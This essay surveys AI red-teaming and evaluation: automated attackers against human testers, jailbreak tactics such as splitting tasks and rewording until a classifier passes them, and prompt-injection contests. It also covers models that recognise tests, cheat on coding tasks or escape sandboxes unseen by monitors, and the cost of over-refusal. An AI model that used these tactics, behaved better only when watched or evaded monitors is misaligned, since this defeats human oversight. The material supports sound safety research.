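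Anthropic tested Anvil against three generations of classifiers on eight biology questions also used in a bug bounty, giving 24 comparisons with human testers. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak in 23 of them and tied in the other. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* gave the same score in October, when Anthropic had already reached a goal set for January 2027, so the comparisons appear to come from the 24-to-48-hour searches in the company's October roadmap update.

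The human results were fairly easy to beat. In one bounty on the biology classifiers, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks but found a highly severe jailbreak for only one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three more. The 24 comparisons reuse the same eight questions, so they are not 24 independent wins. Even so, Anvil clearly found more dangerous attacks in less time. All of these attacks produced a kind of harm that Anthropic had specified beforehand.

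The most useful result on novelty is a comparison of the tactics in human and Anvil attacks. Anthropic sampled records of both and had Claude describe the attacks and sort them into 54 tactics.

| Who found the tactic | Number of tactics | How well they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | Anvil had the higher average score on 21 |
| People only | 18 | Median score 0.38 |
| Anvil only | 6 | Median score 0.65 |

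People used 48 of the tactics and Anvil used 36, including six that people did not use. Anvil missed more than a third of the tactics that people found. It usually carried out the shared tactics better than people did, and its own six scored well. A company that replaced its bounty with Anvil would get attacks that were more severe but less varied.

These counts depend on how Claude separated one tactic from another, and a tactic missing from one side's sample may still appear in its full records. Some of the overlap may also come from the starting tactics that researchers can give Anvil, in which case 30 would overstate how many tactics Anvil worked out for itself. Low scores are a weak reason to ignore the tactics that only people found, because model updates can make weak attacks more effective.

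Anvil also did well at finding universal jailbreaks, which are templates that work on several questions after small changes. Anthropic compared three of Anvil's with the best two from its latest bounty, and Anvil's had more severe results on average and in the worst case. A universal jailbreak matters more than another wording for one question because it can point to a structural weakness in the classifier.

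### Persistence, information and the rules of the contest

Anthropic ran a separate comparison in cybersecurity, with six tasks on each of four deployed versions of its models. Claude had to carry out a complete attack in a simulated environment without triggering the classifiers. Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations, and its first success in each took between half an hour and three and a half hours. Outside experts attempted 22 and reported success in 11.

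Anthropic rejected nine of the experts' 11 successes because the experts had used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the attack code. Anthropic counted only attacks in which the protected model performed every step. This rule is fair for measuring the protected model's safeguards, but a real attacker would have no reason to follow it. Dividing the work between two models is a useful tactic, so a contest that excludes it will understate what people can find.

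In these tests, Anvil mainly split forbidden tasks into parts that each looked harmless, and reworded or translated blocked requests until they passed the classifier. More than 84% of its sessions included at least five attempts in a row to find wording that would pass. Both methods are well known, so Anvil succeeded here more by trying repeatedly than by finding new kinds of attack.

Anvil may also have had better information than the human experts. It could read the classifier's scores, which show how close a blocked request came to passing. If the experts saw only whether the classifier had blocked them, they had much less guidance. Anvil also outperformed Anthropic's previous automated attacker, succeeding in 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks compared with 75 on a similar budget. The older system could rewind conversations, but it lacked tools for reading the scores and exploring complex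 tactics.

Anvil's results also depend on the Claude model that runs it, and stronger models usually break through more often. When Anthropic left the attacking model's safeguards on, the safeguards stopped 97% of the sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Outside teams that use a public model with its safeguards in place will therefore struggle to reproduce Anvil's strongest results.

### Reusing an adaptive attacker for regression tests

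Anthropic also used Anvil on classifiers that stop Claude from revealing its hidden reasoning. In one exercise, human experts needed about 102,200 requests to find their first substantial leak, and Anvil needed 435. The headline ratio of 235 to 1 compares only one first success for each side, so luck can affect it a great deal. By 102,200 requests, Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of its 76 target tasks, which is a steadier comparison. The worst leaks found by Anvil and by the experts were about equally severe, so Anvil found the same kind of failure faster and in more places.

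To compare versions of these classifiers, Anthropic built a library of 79 sessions. Each session pairs a task with a tactic that worked before, and Anvil adapts its attack from there. Using the library cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours and still ranked the versions in the same order. This is a good compromise between replaying stored conversations and searching freely. Anvil can adjust when a model replies differently from last time, which makes many stored conversations fail, but this method is unlikely to reveal a tactic that the library lacks.

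Anthropic then checked whether successive classifiers had improved, using stored attacks, adaptive attacks and real traffic:

| Test | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to leak, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to leak, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
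| Successful extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

All three tests show a change in the same direction, which supports using stored attacks to check the direction of a change. But the size of the change differs between tests. The share of stored attacks that got through fell by a factor of nearly 80, while Anvil needed only three to three and a half times as many requests as before. A team that looked only at the stored attacks would have thought the leak was almost closed.

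The results from real traffic are encouraging because they come from people Anthropic did not choose or instruct. However, Anthropic made other improvements over the same period and does not credit Anvil with the whole decline. The mix of attackers can also change. If the most skilled ones moved to another company's model, the success rate would fall even with the same classifier.

### Failures that nobody specified

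GPT‑Red and Anvil both search for failures that someone has defined, but a search can start from a looser definition. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looks for categories of user request that lead a model to break its character specification, a written description of how it should behave. The categories should be broad enough to occur in real use and narrow enough to cause violations reliably. Searches for a single prompt often end in odd strings of text that no ordinary user would type.

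Such a search might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025. OpenAI's published guidelines already discouraged flattery, so a search based on them could have found, for example, that the model praised users who announced an impulsive decision. This would have counted as new because OpenAI's release tests had not identified it. But the search would have depended on that guideline, and would miss behaviour that breaks no written rule.

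A judge that checks for a long list of concerns, like the one in Anthropic's behavioural audit, also helps because it can record problems that the scenario was not designed to provoke.

OpenAI found some unexpected failures by using a model rather than attacking it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model trained to work on long tasks. The trial revealed failures that existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI suspended access. Before restoring limited access, it turned these failures into new evaluations, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, began monitoring whole runs and gave users more control. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can predict every behaviour.

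An adaptive attacker might have found some of these failures, but only with a judge that could detect them. Long tasks make this harder. An attacker can try thousands of short chats in a day, but each attempt against an agent that works for hours takes hours and leaves a long record for the judge to check.

### What years of fuzzing suggest

Software developers have used continuous automated attacks for much longer. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers, like those that test SQLite, on open-source programs around the clock. In *Regression Greybox Fuzzing*, Zhu and Böhme (2021) studied about 23,000 of its bug reports and classified 77% of the bugs as regressions, meaning that a code change had introduced them. Most of these were therefore new faults rather than old ones that had returned.

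Regressions made up 20% of projects' first reported bugs, but 92% of the bugs reported after a few hundred. When a project joins, the fuzzer first finds old bugs. Once those are gone, it keeps finding bugs mainly because programmers keep changing the code. SQLite's experience with Google's fuzzer fits this pattern.

The same reasoning supports repeating adaptive search whenever a model changes. A second search of an unchanged chatbot will mostly find the same weaknesses as the first, but an update can create new ones. A model update can also affect behaviour more widely than a typical code change, which strengthens the case for searching again.

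Most of the bugs that fuzzers find are new examples of familiar types. A fuzzer typically detects crashes and memory errors, because those are the faults its checking tools can recognise. It may find hundreds of previously unknown memory errors but miss an incorrectly calculated discount. GPT‑Red has the same limitation when it searches thousands of scenarios for actions that its scoring rules define.

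New discoveries also require increasing amounts of computing power. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two fuzzers on nearly 300 open-source programs. They found that twice as many machines can find the same known bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug within a fixed time may require doubling the number of machines again.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose half of an attacker's successes belong to the most common type of failure, a quarter to the next, an eighth to the one after that, and so on. The *k*th type then has probability 1/2^*k* and takes an average of 2^*k* successes to find. The fifth type takes 32, the tenth 1,024 and the twentieth more than a million. Doubling the budget therefore adds about one type. If the shop's $50 search followed this pattern, finding one more type would cost about $100 in total, and finding five more would cost about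 $1,600.

An AI attacker can partly escape this pattern. A conventional fuzzer changes its inputs largely at random, but a language model can analyze why an attack failed, and a better attacker can succeed often where earlier ones rarely did. Anvil completed 43 more tasks than its predecessor on a similar budget, although these were additional tasks, not new types of failure. After searching for a while, a team will therefore probably learn more from changing the attacker, goal or point of entry than from running the same search ten times as long.

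### Estimating what a search has missed

A team can estimate how close a search is to running out of new types. The method, called the Good–Turing estimate, goes back to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a search has produced *n* successful attacks, and *f*₁ types of attack appear exactly once among them, then

probability that the next success is of an unseen type ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

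Suppose the shop collects 1,000 successful attacks, and six types appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next success will be a new type is 6/1,000, or 0.6%. This works because if we pick one of the 1,000 successes at random, there is a 0.6% chance that its type doesn't appear among the other 999. The next success should have about the same chance of being a type that doesn't appear among the first 1,000.

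A probability of 0.6% sounds reassuring, but it adds up. The chance of at least one new type in the next 100 successes is

1 − 0.994^100 ≈ 45%

The estimate is also imprecise because it depends on only six cases. The shop could easily have got 0.3% or 1% by chance. The estimate also doesn't show how many types are missing, since one type that accounts for 0.6% of successes would produce the same estimate as 600 types that each account for 0.001%. A rare type could also do serious harm, such as exposing every customer's order.

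The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a type. If all 1,000 attacks use different words and the shop counts each wording separately, *f*₁ is 1,000 and the estimate is 100%. If it groups them by tactic, it might get the 0.6%. If it groups them by unwanted behaviour, and the judge checks only for leaked orders, there is one type and the estimate is zero. That zero would not be evidence about unauthorised refunds, because the judge could not have recorded any.

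The estimate also assumes that the successes are independent draws from the same source. Adaptive search breaks this assumption because each result influences the next attempt. If the attacker discovers a rare tactic and immediately tries 20 variations that also work, the tactic appears 21 times and no longer counts towards *f*₁. If the attacker did this with all six rare tactics, *f*₁ would drop to zero, and the shop would conclude that it had found everything.

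A reward for variety can have the opposite effect. An attacker that avoids tactics it has already used will succeed only once with many of them, which raises *f*₁. The attacker may also improve during the search, so its early successes are a poor guide to what it will find next.

The shop can reduce the problem by running many separate searches, each with the same starting instructions and no memory of the others, and counting only the first success from each. Suppose it runs 200 searches, 120 of them succeed, and six tactics appear exactly once among those first successes. The estimate is then 6/120, or 5%, more than eight times the earlier figure. This estimate still applies only to this attacker, these goals, and this version of the chatbot.

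Comparing what two different attackers found gives another estimate of how many tactics remain undiscovered. Biologists count animals in a similar way, by marking those they catch and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. People also found 30 of Anvil's 36 tactics, or 83%. If that share holds for all tactics, the 48 that people found are 83% of the total, which would be about 58. People and Anvil found 54 between them, so about four would remain undiscovered.

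The estimate of four is probably too low. It assumes that people and Anvil find tactics independently, but obvious tactics are easy for both to find, and Anvil could start from tactics that researchers suggested. This increases the overlap and makes the search look more complete than it is. The estimate also covers only tactics against eight biology questions, so it cannot include an attack through a new tool or a harm that Anthropic did not ask about.

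## Do the scores keep their meaning when models are trained on the tests or recognise them?

Developers can use the attacks a search finds to train a model, or they can keep them as tests. If they use the same attacks for both, the score will improve even if the model is no safer against other attacks. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use.

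### From failed test to training example

Suppose 40 of the shop's 400 stored attacks succeed, a rate of 10%. The shop sends those 40 conversations to its supplier, which adds them to the training data for the next version. Only four of the 400 attacks succeed on that version. The shop then hires a tester who has never seen the suite to write 400 new attacks with the same goals. These succeed 12% of the time on the old version and 10% on the new one.

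The success rate fell by 9 points on the stored attacks but by 2 on the new ones. Sampling error aside, less than a quarter of the improvement carried over to the new attacks. If the shop had tried the new attacks only on the new version, it could not have told whether the training was too narrow or the new attacks were harder.

In this example the test cases themselves leaked into the training data. Public test suites are especially prone to this because developers may collect them by accident when gathering text from the web. Developers can search their data for exact copies, but translations and paraphrases are harder to find.

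Developers make models more resistant by training them on attacks similar to those in the tests, rather than on the tests themselves. A model that has learned to reject thousands of varied false claims of authority is safer as a result. But its low score on that family of attacks is little evidence of how it would handle instructions hidden in a delivery note.

A score can also improve without any training on the suite if the developer repeatedly picks the checkpoint that does best. Suppose 20 checkpoints each have a true attack success rate of 4%, and the developer sends 500 attacks to each. An average of 20 attacks per checkpoint will succeed. If the results vary independently, the best-scoring checkpoint will have about 12 successful attacks, or 2.4%, by chance. On a fresh set of attacks, its rate would be about 4% again.

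This effect may be modest in practice. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, van Gemert (2026) tested the effect of choosing a model's training settings by its test score. On two image datasets and three language tasks, this inflated the scores, but often by less than the variation from other sources of noise, and the ranking of models hardly changed. However, these were ordinary classification tasks, and nobody was studying the wrong answers to design the next model.

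Application teams tune their prompts to the tests. The essay *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful* describes people rewording a prompt until it scores well on a test they still regard as held out. The shop would do the same if it edited its system prompt after every nightly failure.

Adjusting fixes in response to a held-out test's failures makes a pass less informative than using the test only to choose among finished fixes. Suppose there are 100 possible fixes for the audit weakness, of which 20 work generally and 80 work only on familiar wording. If 90% of the general fixes and 20% of the narrow ones pass the test, 18 general and 16 narrow fixes pass. A fix that passes has a 53% chance of being general, up from 20%. But if the team adjusts every failing fix until it passes, all 100 pass and only 20 are general, so the chance is back to 20%.

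### What OpenAI's 0.05% measures

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, fails on 0.05% of GPT‑Red's direct prompt injections. This figure excludes attacks through browsing and developer tools, which OpenAI counts separately as indirect injections. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT‑Red, so the figure partly measures how well the model learned to resist that particular attacker.

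The held-out environments rule out the simplest explanation, that GPT-5.6 memorised the training scenarios. However, the attacker is still GPT-Red. If its training led it to reuse certain tactics or phrasings, GPT-5.6 could learn to recognise them in any environment.

GPT‑Red had also finished its own training before OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. It can still adapt during a search, but its training did not teach it what works on GPT-5.6. Training GPT‑Red further against GPT-5.6 would make the test harder. OpenAI says that scaling up this kind of training has uncovered new threats that break existing models.

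Some of OpenAI's other results describe particular benchmarks and classes of attack:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| GPT‑Red's direct injections, in held-out environments | 0.05% succeed |
| "Fake Chain-of-Thought" attacks | Under 10% succeed, down from over 95% on GPT-5.1 |
| OpenAI's hardest direct-injection benchmark | One-sixth as many failures as the best production model four months earlier |
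| Several indirect-injection benchmarks | Over 97% accuracy |

These results all support the claim that GPT-5.6 is more robust, but the headline rate of one failure in 2,000 may not hold for every kind of attack. OpenAI says only that fake chain-of-thought attacks succeed less than 10% of the time. The actual rate could be much lower, but if it is just under 10%, it is almost 200 times the headline rate. An average over all of GPT‑Red's attempts can hide a tactic that still works fairly often.

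OpenAI describes the indirect-injection benchmarks as saturated, meaning that current models nearly always pass them. A saturated test can no longer show which model is better or measure much further improvement, but it can still reveal a regression, as one such test did for GPT-5.5. To find out why a test has saturated, a developer can write new attacks of the same kind. If the model resists those too, the improvement is probably real, but if it often fails, it has learned the benchmark.

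An independent attacker would bring different tactics and perhaps a different definition of success. Several of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks. If an outside attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 in 1% of attempts, OpenAI's result would hold up well, even though 1% is 20 times the published rate. If it succeeded in 50%, it would be fair to conclude that much of the training had taught GPT-5.6 to recognise GPT‑Red. The same attacker should also try an older model, to show how much of the improvement carries over to attackers other than GPT‑Red.

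### An AI agent tunes a model on 338 questions

A small experiment from November 2026 shows how to read a held-out score. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) started with a copy of Google's Gemma 4 12B that someone had altered to stop it refusing requests. They gave an AI agent, GPT-6.1 Sol, 12 hours to make the model safe again while keeping it useful.

The agent could test its work on 338 development questions any number of times. In each round, it wrote example conversations, trained a new add-on to the altered model and studied the results. Another model graded each answer three times. Answers scored higher if they avoided harmful help and needless refusals, gave valid reasons for refusing and offered permitted help. The agent had to commit to one candidate before it was tested on 337 held-out questions.

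| Held-out result | Google's official release | Altered model at the start | Agent's chosen candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 79.52 | 45.51 | 93.30 |
| Verdicts of harmful help | 26 of 663 (3.9%) | 470 of 663 (70.9%) | 1 of 663 (0.2%) |
| Verdicts of needless refusal | 8 of 348 (2.3%) | 0 of 348 (0%) | 25 of 348 (7.2%) |

The drop in harmful help carried over almost completely to questions the agent had not used, so the model had learned more than a list of 338 answers.

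The results for needless refusals carried over less well to the held-out questions. A candidate was ruled out if it raised the rate of needless refusals more than 5 points above the altered model's. The chosen candidate met that limit on the development questions, but on the held-out questions the rise was 7.2 points, at least 2.2 points more.

That gap could be chance. The 348 verdicts cover only 116 harmless questions, and if the true rate were 5%, the rate measured on 116 questions would typically be off by about 2 points. Selection may also have contributed. The candidate's label, C53, suggests that the agent tried dozens of candidates, and one that only just meets a limit on the development questions often does so partly by chance.

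The small gap in harmful help is weaker evidence than it looks, because both sets came from the same two public collections. XSTest mixes harmful questions with harmless ones that resemble them, and StrongREJECT contains harmful requests. The two sets therefore share authors, style and range of topics. They also share a grader, so a model that had learned to produce answers that the grader rates highly would score well on both.

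The comparison with Google's release has a similar weakness. The agent trained its candidate to do well on this scoring formula, including the marks for good explanations, and Google did not, which probably accounts for some of the 14-point lead. Skye and Eam recommend testing on unseen families of scenarios, with human as well as AI review.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to train models to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks, while optimising several benchmarks at once. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in audits that took several messages, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Optimising a safety score can therefore improve behaviour well beyond the original questions. But researchers already knew how to measure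 all of these failures, and the results describe the strongest methods, not a typical attempt.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a test that nobody has trained on can mislead if the model behaves differently when it suspects one. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of tasks when it suspects nothing and in 2% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share *r* of the tasks, the measured rate is

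*r* × 2% + (1 − *r*) × 10%

If the agent suspects a test 60% of the time (*r* = 60%), the measured rate is 5.2%. If the next version suspects a test 90% of the time but is otherwise the same, the measured rate falls to 2.8%. A regression report would show a large improvement, but users who never make the agent suspect a test would see no change.

Recognition matters less in tests that reuse stored jailbreaks than in simulated tasks, which are supposed to stand in for ordinary work. A model that refuses a famous jailbreak because it has seen it many times will also refuse a real attacker who sends the same text.

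On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which explains that several properties that help monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening. According to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, the Chinese news site ifeng reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

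The 96% doesn't measure how often the model recognises a test, because a model can consider the possibility of a test and reject it, and it may do so with real users as well. To measure recognition, testers need both test conversations and real ones, and must count how often the model tells them apart. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models can do this.

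Counting only the cases where a model writes that it is being tested also misses many cases where it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that in AISI's tests the older Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them less often, 72% of the time, but disclosed this more often, in 11% of interactions.

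The problem has probably grown since then. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models managed only six-minute problems. Such a model could presumably also work out that it is being tested without writing that down.

A judge that sees only a model's actions can also miss failures. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes meant to confine them, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. Still, an automated judge given the same information as the monitor would have scored those escapes as passes.

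### Does recognition change the score?

Telling a model that it is in a test can make it behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice used a programming task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the fall for Fable 5.2 is large.

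OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found instead that tests made models look worse than they were. It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real work. The gap was widest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the test's purpose.

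Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that the task was a test had no significant effect, while stating its true purpose substantially improved the results and stating a false one made them substantially worse. That may partly explain the effect on Fable 5.2, because peralice's line mentioned both that the task was a benchmark and what it measured. The models and tasks also differed, so the two results don't contradict each other.

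Recognition can therefore raise or lower a score, so a team can't correct for it by assuming that real behaviour is always worse. It could instead run a sample of its agent tests twice, once with a line stating the test's purpose and once without. A large difference would suggest that the score depends on what the model recognises as the test's purpose.

No published study appears to measure directly whether models recognise a test more easily once developers have reused its format many times. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) links recognition to model size, not to the familiarity of the test.

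In Anthropic's repeated behavioural audit, investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where treating the situation as a test affected a concrete choice. They found this in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, according to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The rise could come from growing familiarity with the audit or from greater general ability. As cheema points out, the figures also don't show whether the awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

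A fairly simple experiment could show directly whether an old test format is becoming easier for models to recognise. A developer could rewrite 200 scenarios from an old suite in a new format, keeping the goals and difficulty the same, and measure how often one model recognises each set as a test. The developer would then repeat the comparison with the next model.

### Keeping a test informative

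A private held-out test protects against leakage, which is why Google's separate testers withhold their prompts from the developers. But the developers then find it harder to diagnose failures, because they cannot read the prompts that caused them. The protection also weakens if they check the score after every adjustment. The shop could reserve 100 attacks for testing releases, record how often it uses them and never edit the system prompt in response to a single case. With only 100 attacks, the test would miss modest changes.

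Rotating the cases limits how long anyone can tune to them, but makes scores harder to compare over time. The shop could replace 100 of its 400 nightly cases each quarter and run the new ones on the current version before the changeover. At the earlier prices, five tries of each would cost about $6. It could then give its supplier the old cases as training data, as long as it stops treating them as held out. The most serious old cases, such as the audit request, should stay in the suite to catch faults that return, even though they no longer measure general robustness.

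Independent attackers test whether a defence works against tactics its developers did not choose. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has worked with AISI, the security company Gray Swan and several AI developers on data from a large public competition to attack AI agents. Such contests need funding and organisers, who have to keep successful attacks away from criminals.

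Findings from adversarial testing are no longer an independent test once a developer has used them to make fixes. AISI gave OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, including universal jailbreaks against its monitoring systems. OpenAI then improved the monitoring against those jailbreaks and tested it on the same set. This is a sensible way to confirm a repair, but only a new search can show whether the monitoring resists other jailbreaks.

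Real traffic avoids some of these problems because users do not write their messages as tests. At Anthropic, for instance, the rate of successful extraction in real traffic fell, which supported the company's results from Anvil. But serious attacks are rare in most products, nobody has labelled the successful ones, and reading conversations intrudes on users' privacy. A failure may also have harmed someone by the time it shows up in real traffic.

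Replaying past conversations through a new model before release reduces that last risk. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes such simulations alongside fixed tests of known risks, monitoring and adversarial audits. For agents, the developer also has to imitate the tools and websites that the original model used, and a poor imitation may reveal to the new model that it is being tested.

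Developers could also keep details of their tests out of training data, as Cam (2026) proposes in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*. Cam considers this technically feasible but acknowledges that the case for it still rests largely on intuition and conceptual arguments. Even with this filtering, a model could recognise a test by its artificial details.

### Tracking needless refusals

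A chatbot could resist every attack by refusing every request, so teams also need to measure over-refusal, the share of legitimate requests that a model turns down, using the same version and settings as in the attack tests. This helps expose crude fixes. If the shop's chatbot has learned to refuse any message that mentions an audit, new audit attacks will fail, but so will an accountant's request for the company's own invoices.

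OpenAI checked GPT-5.6 for this with tasks designed to detect over-refusal and with tests of general ability. It found that normal capabilities were unaffected and concluded that the robustness came from better resistance to malicious instructions.

Skye and Eam's results show why over-refusal needs its own limit. Their candidate had the best combined score by a wide margin even though it exceeded the over-refusal limit. If a service received 100 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones that resembled them, replacing Google's release with the candidate would prevent about four harmful answers but refuse about 490 more harmless requests, at the rates measured on held-out data. That could be worthwhile if the four answers concerned explosives, but probably not if they concerned rude jokes.

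The harmless questions in such tests are deliberately difficult, so most customers would be refused far less often than these rates imply. The shop should also test ordinary requests, such as "Where is my parcel?", because refusing even 1% of those would affect many more people.

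## What do human red-teamers still add?

People decide what counts as a failure, and they can notice one that no scoring rule describes. Suppose a tester tells the shop's chatbot that she wants to cancel a birthday present because her husband has died. The chatbot cancels the order, then suggests other gifts for him. It has leaked nothing and refunded the right person, so every case in the suite would pass. The tester can see that something is wrong and ask why nobody had posed as a bereaved customer before.

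Human red-teamers often have little room to look for new kinds of harm. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study based on interviews with red-teamers, found that teams tend to overlook research on users. One participant described a team of four in which each member monitored a different set of keywords. For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), human testers attacked a model's filters with eight fixed questions, and a jailbreak counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five. The testers could invent new tactics, but they got no credit for finding kinds of harm that the eight questions didn't cover.

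### Microsoft's experience with 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. By October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The team starts from the harm a product could cause and works backwards to the ways it could happen. Its testers play ordinary users as well as attackers, because a harmful reply is probably worse when the user did nothing to provoke it.

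Several of the team's examples began with a question that a stored suite would not have asked:

- **Distressed users.** Testers played people who had lost a relative, wanted mental health advice or talked about harming themselves. Microsoft was still working with psychologists, sociologists and doctors on how to recognise a risky reply.
- **Automated scams.** Testers wondered what criminals could do with a more persuasive model. They jailbroke one, connected it to speech software and built a system that could try to talk a victim into a scam.
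- **Gender bias.** Testers asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without giving either person's gender. They generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the genders by hand.
- **An outdated component.** In a video-processing application, an old piece of ordinary software let a malicious video file reach internal systems. Testing the language model alone would have missed this.

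A program could now repeat the gender test every night, but someone first had to suspect the bias and decide it mattered. The examples are weaker evidence that only people could have found these problems, because Microsoft chose them and did not run an automated search for comparison.

Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarking, which measures harms that people have already defined. They rely heavily on automation, and their team built an automation tool, PyRIT, because Microsoft was releasing too many products to test entirely by hand. But they say such tools should not take people out of the process.

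One of their reasons, that language models were unreliable judges in specialist fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, has probably weakened since January 2025, because models have improved a great deal in those fields. Their point about culture has held up better. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, refusals carried over surprisingly well from English, the only language used in the later stages of training. But a model that refuses the same requests in every language can still miss something that is offensive or dangerous in only one country.

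On 27 July 2026, Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). Its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* says that finding many of the most serious failures requires specialist, multilingual or regional knowledge that no internal team can fully reproduce. The company has given money to 18 university labs on six continents and lets them choose what to study. It is also building a network of specialists who can join its own red-teaming operations.

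The alliance is evidence of what Microsoft thinks it lacks, but the announcement includes no findings. The gifts may also be modest. NYU (2026) reported that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000, and 18 gifts of that size would total $450,000.

At a launch event the same day, Microsoft presented AI agents that search customers' computer systems for weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* quotes David Weston, a Microsoft vice-president, as saying "you need agents to fight agents". The two announcements are compatible. Agents can search for a break-in because security teams largely agree on what one is, while the alliance is meant for problems Microsoft may not know how to recognise.

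### Automated and manual attempts at set challenges

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of human and automated red-teaming. It covers activity on Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges.

The main result counts pairs of one user and one challenge, and a pair is a success if the user eventually solved the challenge. The number of manual pairs below is calculated from the paper's other figures.

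| Approach | Pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Automated and manual | 187 | 63.1% |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Manual only | About 6,280 | 47.6% |

The headline comparison of 69.5% with 47.6% therefore includes mixed approaches in the automated group, although people did part of the work in more than half of that group's pairs.

Persistence probably explains some of the gap, since automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. The researchers also had to infer which sessions were automated. Their initial rules labelled any session with ten or fewer requests as manual and any with more than 1,000 as automated, so someone who lost interest after five tries would count as a manual failure. But users had little reason to automate a challenge they could solve by hand in two minutes. They therefore used automation more on hard challenges, which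 would lower its success rate.

Two of the attacks show what each approach does well. One automated session failed 613 times to extract a protected database table, then succeeded by slightly misspelling the table's name. Few people would have kept trying that long. In another challenge, a person obtained a secret in only 12 attempts by presenting it as the answer to a riddle.

In both cases, the organisers had hidden the secret and written the software that recognised it. Participants could invent a new wording or tactic, but nobody could win by showing that a chatbot treated a grieving customer badly. The study is good evidence that automation helps reach a known goal, and it probably understates how much, because its data predate GPT‑Red and Anvil. It does not measure whether people or machines are better at discovering a harm that nobody has defined. Mulla and colleagues recommend that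 people look for promising ideas and that programs try variations on them.

### Contests and weekly attack cycles

Human testing can also run continuously. The security company Gray Swan began weekly red-teaming challenges in June 2025 (Gray Swan, 2025) and also holds larger contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

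Successful attacks accumulated at a fairly steady rate for every model, but many reused the same idea. The largest group of near-copies contained 63 attacks, all written by one participant, that presented the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel. Small variations of that text worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

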